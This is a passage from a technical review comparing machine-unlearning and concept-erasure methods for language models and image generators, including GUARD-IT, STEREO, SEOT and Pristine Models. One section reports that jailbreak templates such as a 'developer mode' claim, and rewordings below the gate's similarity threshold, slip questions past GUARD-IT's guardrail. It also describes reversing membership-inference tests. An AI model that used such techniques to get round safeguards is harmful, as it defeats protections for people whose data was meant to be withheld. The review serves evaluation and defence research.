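$$h' = (h - \alpha\hat{v})\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha\hat{v} \rVert}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength, and the fraction restores the original length, so only the direction changes. Turani and colleagues keep the length fixed because changing it can disturb the later layers.

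In two dimensions, suppose $p = (1.5, 1)$ and $\bar{h}_r = (2, 0)$. Removing the part of $p$ that lies along $\bar{h}_r$ leaves $v = (0, 1)$. If activations typically have length 2, scaling $v$ to that length gives $\hat{v} = (0, 2)$. For a token with $h = (1.2, 1.6)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, subtracting $\alpha\hat{v}$ gives $(1.2, 1.2)$. Restoring the original length of 2 gives about $(1.41, 1.41)$, so the vector has turned about 8 degrees towards $\bar{h}_r$, the direction for the text to keep.

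The program subtracts the same vector from every token, including those unrelated to the forgotten author, so the gate is essential. When Turani and colleagues removed it and used a single steering vector for everything, the general usefulness score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.60 to 0.00.

The intervention works best about a quarter of the way through the network, at layer 4 of 16 in the smallest Llama model. Turani and colleagues suggest that the network handles facts about particular people at this depth, and that the remaining layers can still form a coherent answer.

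The answers to the question about Al-Kuwaiti's parents show how uneven the results are. With GUARD-IT, the 1-billion-parameter model replied only that their vocations had shaped his worldview. The 3-billion-parameter model said his father was a chef and his mother a florist. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct answer, a florist and a game developer.

TOFU rewards answers that resemble those of a model that was never trained on the author, and invented answers do. An invented answer about a real person could be worse than a refusal, since it gives the user a false biography without warning. Thaker and colleagues see a similar problem with fine-tuning, which produced more invented answers than instructions did in their experiments.

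### The comparison with 16 baselines

Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods on TOFU. By their count, twelve of these edit weights and four act at inference time. The forgetting score combines four measures of how well the model still recalls the forgotten answers, and a higher score means weaker recall. The model trained without the forgotten authors scores about 0.65, so a score near 1 is no improvement. The usefulness score covers the retained authors, real authors and world facts, and the fluency score is low for gibberish. The table gives the results for forgetting ten authors.

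| Method | Forgetting, 1B | Usefulness, 1B | Fluency, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Usefulness, 8B | Fluency, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Trained without the authors | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
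| In-context unlearning | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| ECO | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training objective, destroys the model. In-context unlearning has no effect here, but it was designed for classification. UNDIAL, a fine-tuning method, beats GUARD-IT in all three comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter model. But UNDIAL is less reliable, with a forgetting score of only 0.08 when used to make the 3-billion-parameter model forget two authors.

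GUARD-IT is more consistent than the alternatives at suppressing memorised content without collapsing the model. Turani and colleagues call it the only method that does so in all six combinations of model and forget set, but that claim depends on the thresholds. Their conditions include a forgetting score of at least 0.53 and a fluency of about 0.80, which are GUARD-IT's own lowest results. They count a model as collapsed only if its usefulness falls below half the original or its fluency falls below 0.50. By that definition, NPO never collapsed either, and its forgetting scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

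When the target was two authors, GUARD-IT's forget quality ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, well above TOFU's limit. With ten authors it ranged from 0.001 to 0.009, so the test detected a difference between the models. The two-author set has only 40 questions, too few to reveal subtle differences, so a high p-value there is weak evidence that the models behave alike.

A different kind of test also detects the intervention. An attacker can test whether a text was in the training data by checking whether the model gives it an unusually high probability. Before unlearning, five such attacks distinguished the questions to be forgotten from new ones almost perfectly. With GUARD-IT, four of them were wrong about three times out of four, because the forgotten questions had become less probable than new ones. An attacker who knows this can reverse the test's answers and be right about three times out of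 four.

To separate the gate's effect from the steering's, Turani and colleagues kept the gate and replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score was only 0.13 to 0.14. They attribute this to refusals leaving the probability of the correct answer largely unchanged. However, the model's replies still contained most of the correct answer, with an average overlap of 0.72 to 0.80, which would be impossible if it usually refused. It seems to have often failed to follow the instruction, like the TOFU model that Thaker and colleagues tested. A filter that reliably blocks the answer might have done much better.

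The results beyond TOFU are mixed. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below RMU's 28.2%, and MMLU fell by less than a point. ECO's own paper reports 24.4% for the same model and no loss on MMLU. On MUSE's news articles, GUARD-IT scored close to the model trained without the articles, both on usefulness and on verbatim memory (19.9 against 20.8). But it scored only 0.7 on knowledge of the articles, while the model trained without them scored 33.1, so GUARD-IT evidently also blocks answers that a model could work out from other sources.

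### Quantization and successive requests

Operators often quantize a language model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This can undo fine-tuning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the quantized model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. GUARD-IT avoids this problem by computing its steering vectors from the quantized model.

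Turani and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three Llama models, scoring each method by the harmonic mean of forgetting and usefulness. GUARD-IT's 4-bit and 8-bit scores differed by at most 0.01 in five of six cases. In the sixth, it scored 0.58 at 4 bits and 0.65 at 8 bits. On the largest model, GUARD-IT scored between 0.61 and 0.66, while no fine-tuning method scored above 0.52. On the two smaller models, UNDIAL produced at least as much forgetting as GUARD-IT.

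The same figures don't consistently show that quantization restores knowledge. For the 3-billion-parameter model with two authors to forget, UNDIAL's forgetting score was 0.08 at full precision and 0.70 at 4 bits. Quantization is unlikely to improve forgetting that much, so the full-precision and 4-bit experiments may have used different training settings.

To test successive requests, the team split the questions about ten authors into ten equal parts and had each method forget them one at a time. After six, eight and ten requests, GUARD-IT's combined score was 0.62 on the smallest model and 0.61 on the next smallest. Half of the sixteen combinations of fine-tuning method and model ended at 0.00. A few still scored well, such as SatImp, with 0.52 on the smallest model.

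GUARD-IT can't accumulate damage because each time it groups all the documents received so far and computes new steering vectors from the unchanged model. The fine-tuning methods had to continue from the already edited model. Editing this way also ruined image generators after many edits.

Two details make this result less reassuring. First, the team measured forgetting on all ten parts after every round, and the score reached its final value after six requests. This implies that the model was already withholding much of what the remaining four would cover. Turani and colleagues explain that the parts share topics and produce the same groups, but an operator would not want the model to forget people before anyone asks. Second, regrouping all the documents requires keeping them, so a company that uses GUARD-IT to comply with a deletion request would need to store the text the person wanted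 deleted, at least until the next request.

### The knowledge stays in the weights

The main objection to all these methods is that the withheld knowledge remains in the model. If the gate misses a question, the original model answers it. On the smallest Llama model, with ten authors to forget, GUARD-IT's gate activated for 86% of the questions about them. The other 14% went through unprotected, even though nobody was trying to get around the gate. Seven standard jailbreak templates, such as a claim to be in "developer mode", lowered the activation rate to 74% while leaving the wording of the questions intact. Someone who searched for wordings with a similarity just below 0.55 could probably get more questions past the gate.

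Real requests may also be harder for the gate to sort than TOFU's questions. Simple word matching worked as well as the sentence encoder, which again suggests that the names make TOFU's questions easy to sort. The gate would have less information to sort by if a person's name were common or if questions identified the person only by description.

Thaker and colleagues reply that the objection matters less when a provider controls access. If the original weights have never been public, users see only outputs, and a guardrail can protect these as effectively as fine-tuning can. If the weights are already public, changing later versions cannot withdraw the data. They add that fine-tuning has not proved more robust than guardrails, since other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content from fine-tuned models.

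This reply is convincing for a provider whose users ask ordinary questions, as Thaker and colleagues assume. They didn't test guardrails against users who deliberately try to get past them. They also accept that future laws may require changes to the weights. Turani and colleagues recommend GUARD-IT for models whose weights stay private.

### The four tests

Instructions, filters, ECO and GUARD-IT all leave the base weights unchanged. ECO and GUARD-IT also leave the answer unchanged when their detector isn't triggered. An instruction added to every prompt can affect any answer, as the drop in HellaSwag scores shows.

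Instructions, in-context unlearning and name filters need no training. ECO needs a trained classifier for each target and a tuned noise level. GUARD-IT also needs no training, but the operator has to choose a layer and a strength for each model by trial and error.

Instructions work on any model that follows them, and output filters work on any model. ECO's classifier examines only the prompt text, so it can be used unchanged on other models if the operator can alter their embeddings. The same is true of GUARD-IT's gate, but each model needs its own steering vectors. The right steering strength also varies by model. It was 0.2 to 0.3 for Llama, 0.5 for Google's Gemma and 1.0 for Alibaba's Qwen. Even at 1.0, Qwen's forgetting fell well short of the model trained without the authors. GUARD-IT was tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so its behaviour on much larger ones is unknown.

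An operator can detach any of these methods immediately. Withdrawing a single request from GUARD-IT, however, requires regrouping the remaining documents, because one group may contain text from several requests. Withdrawing one from ECO requires retraining the classifier to learn the new boundary. Operators can also combine the methods, for example by adding an output filter to catch answers that GUARD-IT's gate missed.

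## Thirteen methods compared: leakage against damage to related concepts

A leakage score means little without a measure of damage to related concepts, because even a generator that produces only noise never leaks the erased concept. Damage scores also need leakage scores beside them, since an unmodified generator loses no related concepts. Wang and colleagues measured both for thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They also argue mathematically that no method can avoid the tradeoff if the target concept overlaps with others inside the generator.

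### Four kinds of prompt

The main test has five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. For each target, the team generated pictures from four kinds of prompt. When the target is the horse, they work as follows:

- direct prompts contain the word "horse";
- indirect prompts avoid the word but describe a setting where horses belong, such as a jockey at the racetrack;
- neighbour prompts ask for something similar, such as a donkey;
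- control prompts ask for something unrelated, such as a cactus or a melon.

The words for the indirect prompts come from captions in LAION, a large collection of web images. Captions that mention castles, for instance, often contain "moat" and "drawbridge".

CLIP then gave each picture one of 65 labels. Erasure is the forgetting rate on direct prompts. Indirect recovery is the share of pictures from indirect prompts that get the target's label. Neighbour preservation is CLIP's accuracy on each neighbour after the intervention divided by its accuracy before, averaged across neighbours. If CLIP recognised 80% of the donkeys before and 60% afterwards, donkeys score 75%.

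Without any intervention, 75.5% of the indirect horse prompts produced a horse. ESD lowered this to 33.5% and preserved 81.1% of the neighbours. STEREO, a more aggressive fine-tuning method, lowered it to 7.5% but preserved only 14.7%. STEREO also reduced accuracy on the unrelated controls to 27% of its original level.

Indirect recovery only registers whether the horse is gone. A method that turned the jockey into noise as well would get a perfect score.

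### How STEREO and SEOT work

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, set out to protect a model against people who search for an embedding that brings an erased concept back. Their first stage alternates between erasing the concept and finding an embedding that restores it. The second stage returns to the original weights and fine-tunes them once, using everything the search found. It builds its training objective from a sum of noise estimates:

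$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \sum_j \eta_j\,(\epsilon_{p_j} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The weight $\eta_j$ is negative for the embeddings that restored the concept and positive for a harmless anchor concept, included to protect other content.

Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO largely preserves the quality of harmless content, but later comparisons are less favourable. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO sacrifices image quality for robustness, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that it preserved other concepts significantly worse than less robust methods. *VisualErase* (2026) describes an attack that still often succeeds against STEREO. On a fast graphics card, STEREO took 30 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style.

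SEOT needs no training and corrects the text embedding for each picture. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues developed it in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) for prompts such as "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses. CLIP's text encoder pads every prompt to 77 vectors, and the padding also carries the prompt's meaning. When Li and colleagues set the vector for "glasses" to zero, the glasses stayed. Zeroing the padding as well removed them but often changed other things.

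SEOT therefore reduces the unwanted content more selectively. It puts the vector for the unwanted word and the padding vectors into one matrix and splits the matrix into directions, each with a strength $\sigma$. It then replaces each strength with

$$\hat{\sigma} = e^{-\sigma}\,\sigma$$

SEOT reduces a direction with a strength of 3 to 0.15, but one with a strength of 0.1 only to 0.09. This works if the strongest directions represent the unwanted word, as they seemed to in Li and colleagues' examples. During the first 20 denoising steps, SEOT also adjusts the embedding to change where the unwanted word draws attention and keep attention to the other words unchanged. The procedure takes about 35 seconds per picture.

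SEOT acts on the tokens of the unwanted word, but indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey, have no token for "horse". SEOT still cut the rate of horses on these prompts from 75.5% to 38.5%, so the version in the comparison must alter them too.

### The scores

The table gives averages over the five targets, or over four for SAeUron, whose released features do not cover castles.

| Method | Erasure | Indirect recovery | Neighbour preservation |
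|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |

For STEREO's erasure, Wang and colleagues' own summary gives 99.8%, but their results for the five targets average 98.5%.

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbour preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely associated with the target, came closest with 94.2% and 76.4%. The thresholds are arbitrary, and TRUST would have met a slightly lower one for preservation.

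Methods that leave the base weights unchanged had very different results. SLD had the lowest indirect recovery of all thirteen methods but lost over 40% of the neighbours, while SEOT preserved most neighbours but leaked far more. SLD had failed against deliberate attacks, but here the team used its strongest setting, and the indirect prompts consist of ordinary words that nobody chose to defeat it.

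Some of the scores depend on how the team set up the methods. The team ran UCE without a list of concepts to keep, although that list is its main protection for related content. SAFREE's list of terms to remove included sub-breeds of the target, some of which may also have been on the list of neighbours to preserve. For SAeUron, the team set the selected features to zero, whereas Cywiński and Deja's original method gives them negative values.

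SAeUron's missing target also affects its comparison with SEOT. On the four animals alone, SEOT's indirect recovery was 29.0%, slightly worse than SAeUron's, and its neighbour preservation was 81.8%.

### When the neighbour is an example of the target

The five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs, and four of the seven neighbours of "horse" (pony, mare, stallion and foal) are horses. An operator who wants to remove dogs would want labradors gone too, but this test counts their loss as collateral damage. STEREO preserved 1.8% of the neighbours of "dog", which may simply mean that it erased dogs thoroughly.

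The opposite problem occurs with snakes, one of five targets the team added later and tested with four methods. ESD scored 97.9% on erasure and 81.3% on neighbour preservation, so it passed both thresholds. But the neighbours were all snakes, including the cobra, python and rattlesnake, so a generator that still draws them can still draw snakes.

The test may also record a success when someone asks for a dog and gets an obvious labrador. It counts "dog" as erased if CLIP's best label for the picture is anything else, and the list of labels includes "labrador" and "puppy". Wang and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 97% of the targets, but they only tested whether it could tell dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles apart.

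Some of the damage is real however the results are interpreted. After STEREO erased horses, the example pictures of donkeys were badly degraded, even though donkeys are not horses. The averages combine such cases with the loss of mares and stallions, which are horses.

### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to the way the denoiser represents concepts. For each prompt, they record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, halfway through the denoising steps, and average it over the picture to get one vector. The vectors of all prompts whose pictures show a horse form the horse's region, $R_u$.

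They then enlarge every region by a distance $\rho$, so that it also includes nearby points. The overlap coefficient, which they call the entanglement coefficient, is the share of the target's enlarged region that also belongs to some other concept:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

At $\kappa = 0$ the target has its region to itself, and at $\kappa = 1$ other concepts cover all of it.

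Such volumes have too many dimensions to compute directly, so the team estimated $\kappa$ using 50 prompts per concept that differ only in the concept word. The estimate is the share of the target's vectors that lie within $\rho$ of a neighbour's vector, where $\rho$ is the median distance between pairs of the target's own vectors.

The estimates range from 0.27 for castle to 0.89 for dog, with horse at 0.81. Mares alone cover 0.78 of the horse's vectors, and adding ponies raises this to 0.81. Donkeys alone cover 0.41, but adding donkeys and zebras to mares and ponies does not increase the total, so the horse's high overlap is mostly with other horses.

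The absolute values also depend on the step at which the team measures them. For castle, the estimate is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. The ranking of the targets is more stable across steps.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem connects the two limits that Wang and colleagues use to define success: $\varepsilon$ for the probability, on any prompt, that the target still appears, and $\gamma$ for the average shift in activations on prompts about other concepts. It also uses a constant $L$, which limits how quickly the probability of a concept can change as the activation moves. Then

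$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The more completely a method erases the target and the more the target overlaps with other concepts, the more the method must disturb those concepts. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any prompt whose activation lies in the horse's region. Before the intervention it produces a horse, and the proof sets the probability at 1. Afterwards the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$.

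2. The probability can change by at most $L$ for each unit that the activation moves. The activation must therefore have moved by at least $\Delta = (1-\varepsilon)/L$.

3. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse's region. The proof assumes that at least the same fraction of prompts about other concepts have activations in the shared part.

4. These prompts must move by at least $\Delta$ too, and the remaining ones move by zero or more. The average shift is therefore at least $\kappa\Delta$.

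Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174 from pairs of prompts. If a horse may still appear 5% of the time, $\Delta$ is $0.95/0.174 \approx 5.5$. The average shift must then be at least 4.4 for horse, where $\kappa = 0.81$, and at least 1.5 for castle. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound is positive whenever $\kappa > 0$, so perfect erasure would rule out perfect preservation.

### Do the assumptions hold?

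Wang and colleagues present the theorem as valid for any mechanism that moves the target's activations by at least a minimum amount. An output filter does not meet this condition, because it can withhold every picture of a horse without moving any activations.

This condition was checked for six methods that erase horses. All six shifted the activations for horse prompts, by 6 to 16 on average, and shifted those for related animals more than those for unrelated things. With TRUST, the average shift was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated things. These results support the general picture, but averages cannot show that the condition holds for every prompt in the region, as it requires.

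The estimate of $L$ has a similar gap. The team compared different prompts on the original generator, but the proof requires a comparison of the same prompt on the original and edited generators. A U-Net also has connections that bypass the middle layer, so an edit might remove the horse while hardly changing the activation at the probe. The team includes such effects in $L$, but then the value measured on the original generator may not apply.

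Step 3 is harder to defend. It uses $\kappa$, the share of the horse's region that overlaps with other concepts, but the proof requires the share of prompts about other concepts that fall in that overlap. Suppose the other concepts are the remaining 64 labels in the test, each equally common. Only seven of them are neighbours of the horse, and distant concepts contribute almost nothing to the overlap, so at most about 11% of the prompts could fall in it, not 81%. The appendix justifies the step by assuming that prompts are spread evenly over their regions, but that would give the overlap's share of the other concepts' regions, not $\kappa$. Replacing $\kappa$ with the actual share of prompts would repair the step but usually weaken the bound.

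Step 4 has a deeper problem. A prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does differ by 1 in their probability of producing a horse, so by the definition of $L$ their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart, or about 5.7. The horse and donkey regions can therefore overlap only because the team enlarged both. The proof extends the minimum shift to the enlarged region "by continuity", but the distance this extension must cover is at least as large as the shift itself. In principle, an intervention could satisfy both of the theorem's stated assumptions without damaging any donkey, by moving every horse activation onto a donkey's and leaving the donkey activations where they are.

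The argument is much stronger for mares and jockeys. A picture of a mare shows a horse, so no method can remove all horses and still produce pictures of mares.

Work on representations supports the same tradeoff with a different argument. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines erasure as perfect if the remaining representation contains no information about the concept, and derives an upper limit on how much other information it can retain. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) found that a kept feature degraded gradually as its dependence on the erased concept increased, while features independent of the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable. But a safety intervention only has to keep a concept, such as horses, out of the pictures, which is a weaker requirement than deleting all information about it.

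### Could a gate separate a horse from a donkey?

The continuity step assumes that similar activations move by similar amounts. A gate breaks this assumption by design. "A horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field" may produce similar activations in the denoiser, but a detector that works from the prompt can alter the first and leave the second unchanged. For example, when Nguyen and Patel's classifier targeted Van Gogh, pictures in other artists' styles stayed identical.

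Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to text embeddings to see whether the overlap already exists in the text. In SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with others, and the exception was castle. In T5, one of FLUX's text encoders, they found no overlap for any of the five main targets. However, the overlap estimate may not predict how well a trained detector works. Nguyen and Patel's nudity detector raised more false alarms with T5 than with CLIP.

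The jockey is harder for a gate to handle than the donkey, because improving the detector would not settle whether "a jockey at the racetrack" counts as a request for a horse. *TEA*'s example of a woman taking a bath poses the same problem for nudity.

None of the thirteen methods classifies the whole prompt before it acts, so the comparison does not test how well a gate in front of the generator would work. The closest method is CPE, which trains small gates inside the attention layers. It erased 99.6% of the direct requests and preserved 99.6% of the controls, but preserved only 71.9% of the neighbours.

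### How damage rose with overlap

If the theory is right, erasing a target that overlaps more with related concepts should damage those concepts more. The table shows how well five of the methods preserve related concepts.

| Target | Overlap | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 98.2% | – |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
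| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 97.1% | 82.5% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 4.3% |

The results for STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the two methods trained against attacks, match the prediction exactly. SAeUron's results match it across the four animals and fall sharply on dogs, a drop that its average of 59.0% doesn't show. ESD did best on dogs, the target with the most overlap, but erased only 75% of them. SEOT shows no clear trend.

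Castle is the only main target on which any method in the table passed both thresholds. SEOT reached 98.0% erasure for castle, and AdvUnlearn reached 100%. STEREO still damaged two thirds of the concepts related to castle, so low overlap with the target does not protect related concepts from a method that suppresses too much.

The five added targets fill the range between castle and the animals. Neighbour preservation, averaged over four methods, fell steadily from 65.0% for snake (overlap 0.37) to 58.8% for car (overlap 0.83). The direction fits the theory, but the six-point drop is small compared with the differences between methods.

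Wang and colleagues also measured the shift in activations directly. With STEREO, the average shift on neighbour prompts was 75.9 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. They calculated the value of $L$ that would place each result on the bound. The five values lay between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which they interpret as evidence that STEREO operates at the bound with a single constant.

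$L$ was calculated from the same overlaps and shifts it is supposed to connect, so a stable value shows only that the two were roughly proportional and is not an independent test. The four animals also have similar overlaps and similar shifts, so the comparison is mostly between castles and animals.

The overlaps and the shifts also come from different layers. At the layer where the team measured the shifts, the overlap is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, which reverses their order. Using the overlaps from that layer, the same calculation gives values of $L$ from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, more than a threefold range.

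### SDXL, FLUX and the limit to objects

The team tested ESD on SDXL with three targets. ESD again preserved neighbouring concepts less well as overlap rose, although "castle" had far more overlap than it did on v1.4.

| Target | Overlap on SDXL | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

On SDXL, ESD passed both thresholds for cat and castle, although both targets have considerable overlap. On v1.4, no method in the team's detailed results did so for a target with an overlap above 0.37. The tradeoff may therefore be less severe on SDXL, but three targets and one method are too few to tell.

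FLUX has no cross-attention layer like the one the team probed. A substitute measurement gave an overlap near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it could not test the link between overlap and damage. ESD still clearly damaged related concepts on FLUX. After it erased dogs, cats or castles, neighbour preservation was between 35.6% and 40.5%, while at least 95.3% of the controls survived. For dogs, ESD erased about the same share on all three generators (75%, 77% and 78%), but neighbour preservation fell from 93.5% on v1.4 to 77.1% on SDXL and 35.6% on FLUX. The training settings and the layers ESD changed also differed, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

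All the targets in the comparison are objects. Wang and colleagues did not test nudity, artistic styles or the faces of real people, although removing these is among the main reasons for using the methods. For a face, the neighbours might be other people who look similar. Neighbours for nudity are harder to choose, because swimwear, medical pictures and classical sculpture are all plausible, and the score for collateral damage would depend on which of them the operator wants to keep.

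## Intervening afterwards compared with changing the training

A developer can also keep a generator from producing unwanted content by changing its training. The developer can delete the unwanted pictures from the training data, or train on them but confine what the model learns from them to a part that can later be removed. Either way, nobody has to edit a finished network in which similar concepts, such as horses and donkeys, already produce similar activations. But the developer must know what to restrict before training starts.

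### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, after removing those with graphic violence or sexual content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes the procedure. For each category, the team collected a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled more pictures, including some similar to those the classifier tended to miss, to correct its errors.

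The team set the classifiers' thresholds to let very little unwanted material through, even if that meant removing many harmless pictures. They reasoned that a model can always learn something new from more data later, while making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men. The likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data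 showed women more often in sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might be biased.

The correction gives more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had thinned out. Another classifier looks at a picture $x$ and estimates whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The picture's weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

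Suppose that half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs now make up a third of what is left. In an equal mix of filtered and unfiltered data, a dog picture therefore has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, so it gets a weight of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. A cat picture gets 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

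With these weights, the reductions of 14% and 6% became 1% and −1%. But weights can only amplify pictures that are still in the dataset, so they couldn't have restored a certain kind of clothing or pose if the filters had removed every picture of it.

Deleting data does not always make a generator worse. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, to stop the model from reproducing training pictures. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. The damage presumably depends on whether the deleted pictures contain something that the others lack.

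Filtering did not replace later safeguards either. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions biases that the filtering classifier may have learned. It also lists measures outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusal to write prompts for certain pictures.

### What it costs to train again

Training Stable Diffusion v2 took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Lee and colleagues, or about seventeen years on a single graphics card. That is over a thousand times the GPU time needed to train SAeUron's two autoencoders and over a hundred thousand times that needed to train one SPM adapter. A closed-form edit such as UCE takes almost no GPU time. The graphics cards differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

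Some interventions also add computing time whenever the generator runs. In measurements, SLD and SAFREE each added roughly three seconds per picture. On similar hardware, that would add up to 150,000 GPU-hours after 180 million pictures. Most operators will never generate that many pictures, though a very popular service could.

Filtering the training data adds the full cost of retraining only when a restriction arises after the model is finished. If a developer is about to train a new generator anyway, filtering adds the cost of the classifiers and labelling, and may reduce quality somewhat.

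### Isolating concepts during training

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Adobe Research try to avoid that loss of quality. A photograph of a rifle on sand can teach a generator about rifles, but also about sand, shadows and camera angles. The team wants the generator to learn those other things and keep them after it loses its knowledge of rifles.

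The generator has three sets of attention layers, called branches. The safe branch learns to draw allowed objects, the unsafe branch learns to draw restricted ones, and the shared branch learns everything else. A language model splits each training caption between the shared branch and one of the other two. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "A dark object resting on sand" for the shared one. If the picture shows a fox instead of a rifle, the part naming the fox goes to the safe branch.

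Each branch encodes its own text separately, so the shared branch never receives the word "rifle". The picture's internal features $x$ then receive the sum of two updates:

$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

The second update comes from the safe branch or the unsafe branch, depending on the picture. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch and keeps the other two.

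A small experiment with handwritten digits shows what this is meant to achieve. The digits 0 to 4 were allowed and 5 to 9 restricted, and only restricted digits appeared in thick strokes. After the team removed the unsafe branch, the model could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, but not a 9.

Anyone who removes a plug-and-play module such as SPM brings the unsafe content back. If training instead confines that content to a separate branch, the developer can remove the branch before publishing the model, and users can't restore it unless it leaks.

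### The Dog Setting

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the "Dog Setting", the 131 allowed classes were dog breeds, wolves, foxes and similar animals, and the dogsled. The other 869, from ladybirds to garbage trucks, stood in for unsafe content. The team trained three denoisers from scratch with Stable Diffusion's architecture: one on all the pictures, one on only the allowed pictures, and one with the three branches. They then applied four existing methods to the model trained on all the pictures: UCE, SPEED, SAFREE and ScaPre, a recent method that edits the weights to remove many concepts at once.

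An image classifier checked whether each model drew what the prompt named. To combine the results, Sundara Rajan and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the score on allowed classes, $a$, and one minus the score on restricted classes, $r$:

$$\text{balanced score} = \frac{2\,a\,(1-r)}{a + (1-r)}$$

UCE's accuracy was 0.79 on allowed classes and 0.07 on restricted ones, so its balanced accuracy is $2 \times 0.79 \times 0.93 / 1.72 = 0.85$. The same formula gives a balanced precision and a balanced recall. Precision here measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover.

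| Model | Accuracy, allowed | Accuracy, restricted | Balanced accuracy | Balanced precision | Balanced recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| All data, then ScaPre | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| All data, then SAFREE | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| All data, then SPEED | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| All data, then UCE | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
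| Allowed data only | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Pristine | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

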